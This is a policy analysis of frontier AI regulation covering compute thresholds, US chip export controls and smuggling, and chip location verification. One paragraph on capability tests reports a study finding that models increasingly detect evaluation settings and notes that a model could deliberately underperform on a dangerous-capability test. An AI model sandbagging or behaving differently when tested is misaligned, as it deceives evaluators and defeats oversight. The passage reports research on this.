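A fixed compute threshold also becomes less strict as training methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. At eight months, performance that took 10^26 FLOP to reach would take 10^25 a little over two years later. At 14 months, the same reduction would take almost four years.

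Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that such estimates could be off by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the gain may come from better data, or from a few inventions that help large training runs more than small ones. If those inventions are the explanation, small developers benefit less than the average suggests, and dangerous abilities will take longer to appear in models below the threshold.

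In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. By the Chinchilla formula given earlier, a fall of 0.14 took 170 times as much compute. OpenAI's compute can't have grown nearly that much in a year, so better methods or data probably explain a good part of the improvement. The comparison is loose because the formula describes ordinary text and OpenAI measured code.

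The forum user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then within a few months fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used much larger clusters. On this account, the sudden bend in the curve is mostly delayed progress, and the underlying trend may be much steadier.

Compute thresholds rely on a FLOP count, which would reflect the jump if bigger training runs produced it, but not if better research did. METR's chart plots loss against release date, not compute, so it can't separate the two causes. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the sample of code was small and that one critic suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Still, even gw's account includes two years of research gains, so 10^25 FLOP almost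 certainly produces a more capable model now than when the EU chose that number.

### Distillation and longer thinking

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can pass on much of the larger model's ability using far less compute. The original RAISE Act tried to address this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. New York dropped that clause when it adopted California's definition. A large company that distils its own frontier model still has its company-wide duties in both states, but another company that trains on the same outputs may have none, and a regulator would find it hard to prove where the outputs came from.

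Training after the pretraining stage has also become more important. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a general scale of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while its products became far more capable. European and Californian law both count reinforcement learning, so the objection is that a simple total weights every FLOP equally, when a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add more ability than a FLOP of pretraining.

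None of these laws counts the compute a model uses after release, though reasoning models and agents often perform better with more of it. For the model in the worked example, a 1,000-token answer takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP and a 10-million-token task takes 4 × 10^18 FLOP. The longer run uses 10,000 times as much compute and may accomplish something the shorter one couldn't, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

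The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong signs of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A safety test that gives a model only a few minutes per task could therefore miss what the model can do for a customer with a larger budget.

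Together, these trends let a developer stay below a compute threshold and still build a model with capabilities similar to those of models above it.

### The case for a rough first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these objections. They reply that the number is a first filter for choosing which models to examine, and that further tests should decide how dangerous a model is. The filter costs little to use and is hard to dispute, and developers can apply it before they spend money on training. It also leaves out nearly every company that uses AI, so a hospital or a bank can fine-tune a model without needing legal advice on whether it has become a frontier developer.

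A compute threshold can catch a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Catching a harmless model makes its developer do unnecessary testing and paperwork, which the largest companies can easily afford. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody may examine it before release. This is a good reason to set the threshold low, but a low threshold catches more models every year, and an office with a small staff can read only so many reports.

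The defence is more convincing in the EU than in the American states. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, though it first has to find the model and learn that it is dangerous. California's regulators have no such power. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) acknowledges that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law. It requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. That should keep the threshold from becoming absurd, but several generations of models could be released before a recommendation becomes law.

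### Alternatives to counting compute

Revenue is easy to verify, since companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. A revenue threshold also protects small businesses and helps identify developers that can afford safety specialists. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A new laboratory with billions from investors and no customers would escape California's heavier duties unless its backers counted as affiliates, and Steptoe thinks major investors might. Revenue seems better suited to deciding how much a developer must do than to deciding whether its model needs attention.

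Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than training compute does. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, it hardly matters how much compute was used to train it. But someone has to build and run the tests, and developers can run them only after at least part of the training is finished. Legislators would also have to specify which results trigger which duties, and good tests go out of date quickly.

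Models may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested. In a study from METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. This is a bigger problem for alignment tests than for capability tests, but a model that recognised a test of dangerous capabilities could in principle underperform on purpose.

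OpenAI has proposed pretraining loss as another measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use it to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Each company would agree not to pass certain levels of loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has an advantage over FLOP because it reflects improvements in algorithms and data. Developers also already track it.

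A limit on loss has serious drawbacks, however. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss ignores reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Companies' loss figures are hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently and use different test data. Pachocki and Kaplan are discussing voluntary limits on the pace of development, but a law would need at least a common test set that no developer had trained on.

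A government could also regulate the developer as a whole. Large developers would have to secure all their model weights, protect employees who report dangers and assess risks across the company, regardless of which models passed a compute threshold. SB 53 already does this in part by requiring risk plans from large developers. Company-wide duties suit developers that don't release their most powerful models. OpenAI's published curve, for example, includes an internal model with a lower loss than any it had released. Rules that apply only from release would come too late to address the risks of using such a model inside the company.

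These duties make it less important to count each model exactly, because a distilled or heavily modified version still belongs to a supervised company. They don't help with a developer the government has never heard of. A law still has to specify which companies it covers, and for a new laboratory with no revenue or finished model, planned training compute is one of the few things a regulator can measure.

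## Export controls on chips and on rented computing

American companies design most of the best AI chips, so the US government can make them hard for a laboratory in Beijing to get, even though American law can't make that laboratory report a training run. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 19 November 2026 it also began to restrict chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

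### How the rules classify a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. It is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100's speed on 16-bit numbers gives it a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and its speed on 8-bit numbers gives the same result. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

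The rules also limit performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. Without this second test, a designer could sell a smaller chip just under the TPP limit and customers could buy more of them. The H100's area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. A data-centre chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A second category covers somewhat weaker chips, with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

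Nvidia designed its H20 for China around these thresholds. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 put it just outside both categories. But it reads 4 terabytes per second from memory, more than the H100, which makes it very useful for inference. TPP does not measure memory speed, so the formula rated the chip as weak. The US government required a licence for the H20 anyway in April 2025.

### What a licence requirement does

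Under a licence requirement, an exporter can ship the chip only if BIS approves its application, and BIS consults other departments before it decides. The decision depends largely on the review policy for that kind of application. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS nearly always refuses, while under "case-by-case review" officials weigh each application.

The requirement also applies when someone resells the chip from one foreign country to another. It covers chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because US rules extend to foreign goods made with American technology. Sellers are liable for what they know about a chip's destination, and knowing that a destination is highly probable counts as knowledge, so a company can't protect itself by not asking. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

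### From October 2022 to the Diffusion Rule

The first controls covered the whole of China, although Washington's main worry was the Chinese military. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a ban on sales to the military alone would have achieved little, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to make the best commercial AI available to the armed forces.

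The 2022 rule restricted chips that reached thresholds for both processing performance and the speed of their connection to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections, and sold them to China legally. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that BIS had put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated what a buyer could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

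In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and added one for performance density. In a collection of expert reactions from CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, Paul Scharre described how difficult it was to cut off leading-edge chips without unduly constraining American companies. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the package as a bet that allies would eventually join in and that American innovation would outpace Chinese efforts to replace American technology. BIS tightened the rules again in December 2024. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, besides imposing the controls on high-bandwidth memory described earlier, it added 140 companies to the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

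A month later, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended licence requirements to almost the whole world. About 18 close allies could still buy freely. Most other countries got a national allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, about 50,000 H100s, and approved data-centre operators could import more. Small orders needed no licence. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters, set the limit for these orders at 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

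Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that chip and AI executives said the rule would hold back development, and that European Union officials feared losing access to chips. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it did not formally remove the rule for another year and a half.

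### Selling the H200 to China

In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into the regulations on 15 January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies.

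To sell chips to China, the exporter must show that the sales won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and several other countries.

Shipments of a product to China and Macau are also capped at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), a blog post from a data-centre contractor, relays a CNAS analysis of selling China 850,000 H200s, which the cap would allow only if 1.7 million were shipped to American customers. According to the post, 850,000 is about twice the 390,000 H200-equivalents that Chinese factories would make in 2026, so the sales could triple China's supply. On Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's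 output, they would roughly double it. Either way the addition is large, and the cap does little to prevent it because it depends on how many H200s Americans buy, not on how much computing power would be dangerous in China.

The rule applies only to shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, although until November it could rent them there.

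### How the November rule reaches rented chips

BIS had long held that renting out computing power isn't an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese developer could therefore legally rent chips that companies were barred from selling to it. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) gives two examples. INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent arranged to use 15,000 through a Japanese provider.

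The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to treat some kinds of remote access as exports. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that the bill would still need to pass the Senate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already issued a rule on remote access. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes it as the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on physical shipments, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work.

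The rule still doesn't treat renting as an export. It requires a licence for the chips themselves if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP. Data centres that share resources and balance work across a network count as one. The seller must also count chips built into a foreign product, and the requirement can apply later if an existing data centre changes its customers.

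Data centres that already provided this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals contestable, and an operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may well challenge them. The public can comment until 19 January, and both the threshold and the definition of linked sites may change afterwards.

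Sellers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a risk that the chips will be sent on to China. They don't need one if the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, but they must report the transaction. The exemption gives American cloud companies in Malaysia an advantage over Malaysian ones, whatever its security value.

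The same rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, but keeps the provision that extends BIS's chip rules to foreign-made chips worldwide.

### Twelve million TPP in chips

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold of 12 million. A B300 performs 13,500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 13,500 × 4, or 54,000. About 220 B300s reach the threshold, and they would fill roughly three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

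| Chip | TPP | Number that reaches 12 million TPP | Review policy for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 15,800 | 760 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 570 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 330 | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 220 | Presumption of denial |

The limit is low for frontier training. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. In one year they could do about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold for systemic risk. INF Tech's 2,300 chips, if they were B200s, amount to about seven times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 chips amount to about 45 times the limit.

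But 760 H100s are enough to train and run large models. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so a cluster at the new limit could finish the run in about five months instead of two. It could also hold about 30 copies of the 900-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, or serve the 70-billion-parameter one to nearly 5 million people. A large company would need far more chips than the limit allows to serve all its users abroad, so the rule probably affects mass-market services as much as training.

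The threshold also gets stricter as chips improve at low-precision arithmetic. For a developer that trains in 16-bit numbers, 220 B300s provide about a third less computing power than 760 H100s with the same total TPP.

### How many chips reach China illegally

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. In 2025, CNAS researchers estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

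Researchers can estimate the scale of smuggling by starting from known cases and judging how many others remain hidden, or by comparing chip sales with the data centres that could plausibly hold them. Both methods rely heavily on judgement. In a case made public in December 2025, US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's central estimate. Either most smuggling goes undetected or the estimate is too high, and there isn't enough evidence in the known cases to tell which.

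The people who produce or dispute these figures have interests too. CNAS researchers argue for stricter enforcement, and a large number helps their case. Epoch AI has received much of its money from donors who worry about AI risk, but its estimate covers a more than fivefold range, which suggests it isn't pushing one answer. Nvidia earns revenue on each chip it sells, wherever the chip ends up, and in May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of diversion.

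Jensen Huang took a different position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as telling the committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), was more defensive. He wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. He also announced a new chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls.

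The admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, since it goes against Nvidia's interest, but Huang gave no figure, and his beliefs about customers don't establish where the chips went. Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia. US prosecutors are examining whether it helped move Nvidia products to China, and the company has denied wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also raised reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

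BIS has few people to enforce all this. In 2025 it had roughly 500 to 600 employees, who handled exports of every kind, from machine tools to aircraft parts. One export control officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Four of the five countries that the November rule adds are in that region, so unless BIS has hired since, that officer's territory now includes some of the busiest licensing cases. Former officials interviewed for CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) allege that the Commerce Department failed to act on evidence it already had of smuggling.

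The bureau seems to rely increasingly on punishment. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (CSIS, 2026) reports that penalties are rising while government training for exporters has slowed, and *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also finds BIS engaging less with industry. Large fines can deter a company like Nvidia but do less to deter a small trading firm with few assets. Honest data-centre operators, who must now trace the ultimate parent of every large customer, would benefit from more guidance.

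### The chip bills in the annual defence bill

As of 9 December 2026, both the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act were in the House's final text of the annual defence bill, but neither was law. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text on 8 December and that the House could vote within days. The text also contains the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track their chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure that stays in the text has a very good chance of becoming law. A measure could still be removed before the vote; a year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a similar one, the GAIN AI Act, removed.

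The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already applies a presumption of denial to such chips because their TPP is above 21,000. The ban would mainly stop the president from changing that policy, as he did for the H200. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the legislation would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. That would make the November policy harder for a later administration to reverse.

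The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. McGuire told Reuters that lawmakers had softened the original bill, but that the softened version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that China can buy today.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese developers have described chips as their main problem. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company had never been short of money and that the ban on advanced chips was holding it back. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips also suggests that chips are the main constraint. Chinese companies' spending on chips rented abroad suggests the same, since they probably wouldn't rent them if they could get equally good ones at home. China's small share of the world's AI computing power is also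 consistent with this account.

The controls explain only part of the gap. In February 2025, Alibaba announced plans to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Anthropic now spends nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in five quarters. The difference is partly because Alibaba can't buy the chips it wants, but American companies also have richer investors and more customers who pay for software. Nobody has a good estimate of how much Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

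A shortage of chips also doesn't lead directly to worse models. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, a much smaller gap than the one in hardware. Chinese developers have become unusually efficient, they can learn from published American research, and some can distil American models. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the first version of the rules failed to cover, so the early results are weak evidence of how well the stricter rules work. The controls may have more effect as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning and for running agents for millions of users, because good algorithms only partly make up for a lack of chips in those tasks.

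Critics say the controls gave China's chip industry a large captive market, which subsidies alone could not have done. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. That demand went to Huawei and its domestic competitors. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, much more advanced than the 14- to 16-nanometre chips that the equipment controls were meant to limit China to.

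The phone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the controls probably sped up an effort that was already well under way. TechInsights found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, three months before the first AI chip controls. Beijing had also been subsidising its chip industry for years, and had reason to fear American restrictions after Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

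That effort also depends on equipment. A ban on chip sales increases demand for Huawei's chips, while a ban on chipmaking machines limits how many Huawei can supply. The United States has done both, and the forecasts of Huawei's output given earlier suggest that the limit on supply matters more. The available evidence suggests that the controls have set Chinese AI developers back considerably in access to compute and modestly in the quality of their models. The controls have also boosted Chinese chipmaking, but this gain will not outweigh the loss until well after 2028, unless China makes its own advanced lithography machines sooner than expected.

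Huang told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, and H200 sales to China could in principle take customers from Huawei. But Huawei can't yet meet demand even within China, so for now an H200 sold there mostly adds to the country's computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also predicts that the sales will improve China's ability to build frontier models. The argument for selling will be stronger if Huawei's output catches up with demand.

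### Beijing's response

In July 2026, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It had gone further in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States the day after the American memory controls. It suspended the ban in November 2025 during a trade truce. Such a ban can do real damage to the American building boom because new data-centre power equipment depends on Chinese gallium.

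Chinese officials have also discouraged companies from buying chips that the US government allows them to buy. In September 2025, regulators told the largest technology companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The officials' priority appears to be a domestic chip industry whose supply no foreign government can cut off, and they seem willing to accept slower AI development for a while to get it. American officials who expect H200 sales to keep China dependent on Nvidia therefore need the cooperation of a government that is trying to end that dependence.

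### Safety and national advantage

The controls are mainly meant to secure national advantage. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how the effort to limit rivals' access to compute grew from a matter of technological competition into one of national security, and the senators who questioned Huang spoke almost entirely in those terms. Whether the rules apply depends on a chip's TPP and its buyer's nationality. An American company can train a model on 100,000 B300s in Malaysia subject only to a report from the seller, while a Chinese company needs a licence for 300, regardless of how carefully either company trains its models.

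There is still a safety argument for the controls. A government with a wide lead can let its developers pause for tests much more easily than one with a rival a few months behind. Keeping most advanced chips in friendly countries also leaves fewer places for inspectors to check under a future agreement, and the chips give Washington something to offer in exchange for safety commitments. The size of the lead matters for all of this, and a lag of about seven months isn't much time to investigate a serious problem. The controls also don't require American companies to use that time for safety, so the companies could use it to get further ahead instead.

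The controls could also make safety harder to achieve. A Chinese developer that uses Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia is beyond the reach of American licences and cloud providers, but if it rents Nvidia chips in Singapore, the cloud provider can check what it is doing or cut it off. Pushing developers from rented Nvidia chips to Huawei chips slows them down now but makes them harder to monitor. The November rule could avoid this if BIS granted licences in return for monitoring, but not if it refused nearly everyone.

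An agreement on dangerous AI would also need China's consent. If Chinese leaders see every American proposal about compute as an effort to hold their country back, they have little reason to accept limits on training or to let inspectors into a site like Horinger. But they might agree sooner because they are behind and want chips. Events since 2022 don't yet show which effect is stronger, because Washington has mostly traded chip access for revenue, minerals and other trade concessions, and has rarely asked for anything on safety in return.

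## Chips that report their location or restrict their use

American officials have few ways to find out where an advanced chip goes after it leaves the country. They can read shipping papers or visit the data centre, but smugglers can forge the papers and stage the visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a case in which US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro sent real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with false serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. The servers' size was apparently no obstacle, although Jensen Huang suggested in May 2025 that Nvidia's hardware was too big to lose, saying that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026).

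A hardware-enabled mechanism is any feature in a chip or its firmware that reports, proves or limits what the chip does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers location reporting, proof of what a chip has computed, and licences that expire. Some mechanisms need only new software on existing chips, while others need circuits that nobody has built.

### How a chip can prove roughly where it is

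The leading method, which IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed in April 2024, works by timing a message. A "landmark" server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time t, the distance d to the chip satisfies

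d ≤ c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond.

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away, so the chip isn't there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. It could still be in Malaysia, Indonesia or southern Vietnam. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance set by each reply time.

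The chip is probably much closer than the formula allows, because several things delay its reply. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. A smuggler can add more delay, but that only increases the distance the formula allows. To fake a location in Malaysia, the smuggler needs a faster reply, and no signal can get from Singapore to Hainan and back in less than about 13 milliseconds. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a busy network can make even a nearby chip's reply slow.

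This is harder near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply within about a millisecond to rule China out. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the method by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says it can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. By the formula, that requires a reply within about half a millisecond, so the landmark would have to be close to the data centre.

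The verifier must also know exactly where the landmarks are. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used the speed-of-light limit to test a cloud GPU's true location and 11 false ones. The measurements ruled out nine of the false locations and accepted the true one. Of the 169 measuring points that responded, one gave an impossibly short time because its registered position was wrong. The researchers' software discarded it, but a system that relied on a landmark with a wrong position could place a smuggled chip in the wrong country.

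### Why the signing key must stay secret

A smuggler who moves a chip to Shenzhen can't pass the timing test by relaying messages through Malaysia, because the trip to Shenzhen and back delays each reply. But if the smuggler copies the chip's key, a cheap computer in Malaysia can sign each random number itself, and the landmark will receive prompt, valid replies even though the chip has left the country.

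Nvidia puts the key into the chip at the factory as part of its Confidential Computing features, which let cloud customers hide their data from the machine's owner. According to *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), Nvidia did not design these features to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. A well-equipped laboratory might be able to extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope.

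The risk of tampering depends on the attacker. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects a company that wants to avoid costs or reporting duties to attack mainly the software, which signed firmware can protect. A well-funded criminal group could also disturb a chip's voltage or measure its power use to extract its secrets. A state could open chips and edit their circuits, but it could hardly do this to thousands of them, so the greater danger from states is a flaw planted during design or manufacture. Ansari concludes that the hardware needn't be unbreakable if cheating costs more than compliance and leaves evidence. Giving each chip its own key makes cheating more expensive, because a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys.

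Tee and Happel suggest identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of keys. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many random starting numbers, and a server would later request one of them from the chip. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

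The fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to compute, much longer than the signal's travel time. An attacker who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of more than 4,000 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge this kind of attack. They also acknowledge that they need to test many more chips and check that fingerprints stay the same despite aging, transport and changes in temperature.

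### Demonstrations and Nvidia's own software

Developers have already demonstrated timed location checks on Nvidia H100s, according to the 2025 Transformer article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. They used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a working system could rely partly on existing servers. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and the higher figure would buy only about 300 of Nvidia's B300 chips.

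*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares these timed checks with physical inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating chips. Only timed checks and physical inspections met all four of its criteria, which require a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. GPS did not meet them. Transformer explains that GPS signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to fake.

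CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks. This result may partly reflect assumptions that all the scenarios share, but its direction is plausible because a server can check a chip every day for almost nothing, while an inspector has to travel. CSET still sees serious shortcomings in timed checks and wants inspectors to follow up on the leads the checks produce.

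Avellar and Grunewald note that chips can't report their location while they sit in a warehouse or on a ship, because they have no power. Smugglers often divert chips at that stage. The first sign of trouble may be that a chip never comes online, and by then the buyer, often a shell company, may have disappeared.

Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own timed check, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Reuters reported in December 2025 that installation would be optional. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also mentions Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Optional software can help honest owners keep an inventory, but smugglers won't install it. It would help enforcement only if sellers had to report chips that failed to reply.

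### Proving what software a chip runs

Attestation lets a chip prove which firmware it is running. When an H100 starts, it checks that Nvidia signed the firmware before loading it. The chip can then use a signing key to sign a report of its identity, firmware and settings, which a verifier compares with a list of approved versions. A valid report proves that a genuine chip is running approved firmware. It doesn't reveal what the chip is computing, because the same firmware can support a hospital's image analysis or an illegal training run.

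Old firmware is a weak point because an owner might reinstall a version that Nvidia signed before anyone found a flaw in it, then use the flaw to take control of the chip. The H100 has protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the protection is probably too weak and new chips could be necessary.

Regulators also want to verify the workload, for example to confirm that a training run stayed below a compute threshold or that a developer ran a required safety test. The developer could run an agreed program in a protected part of the chip and hand over a signed summary, without revealing the model's weights. Ansari reports that the technology isn't ready for training runs that use thousands of chips. The protected part might also be insecure, since researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from similar areas on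 Intel's ordinary processors.

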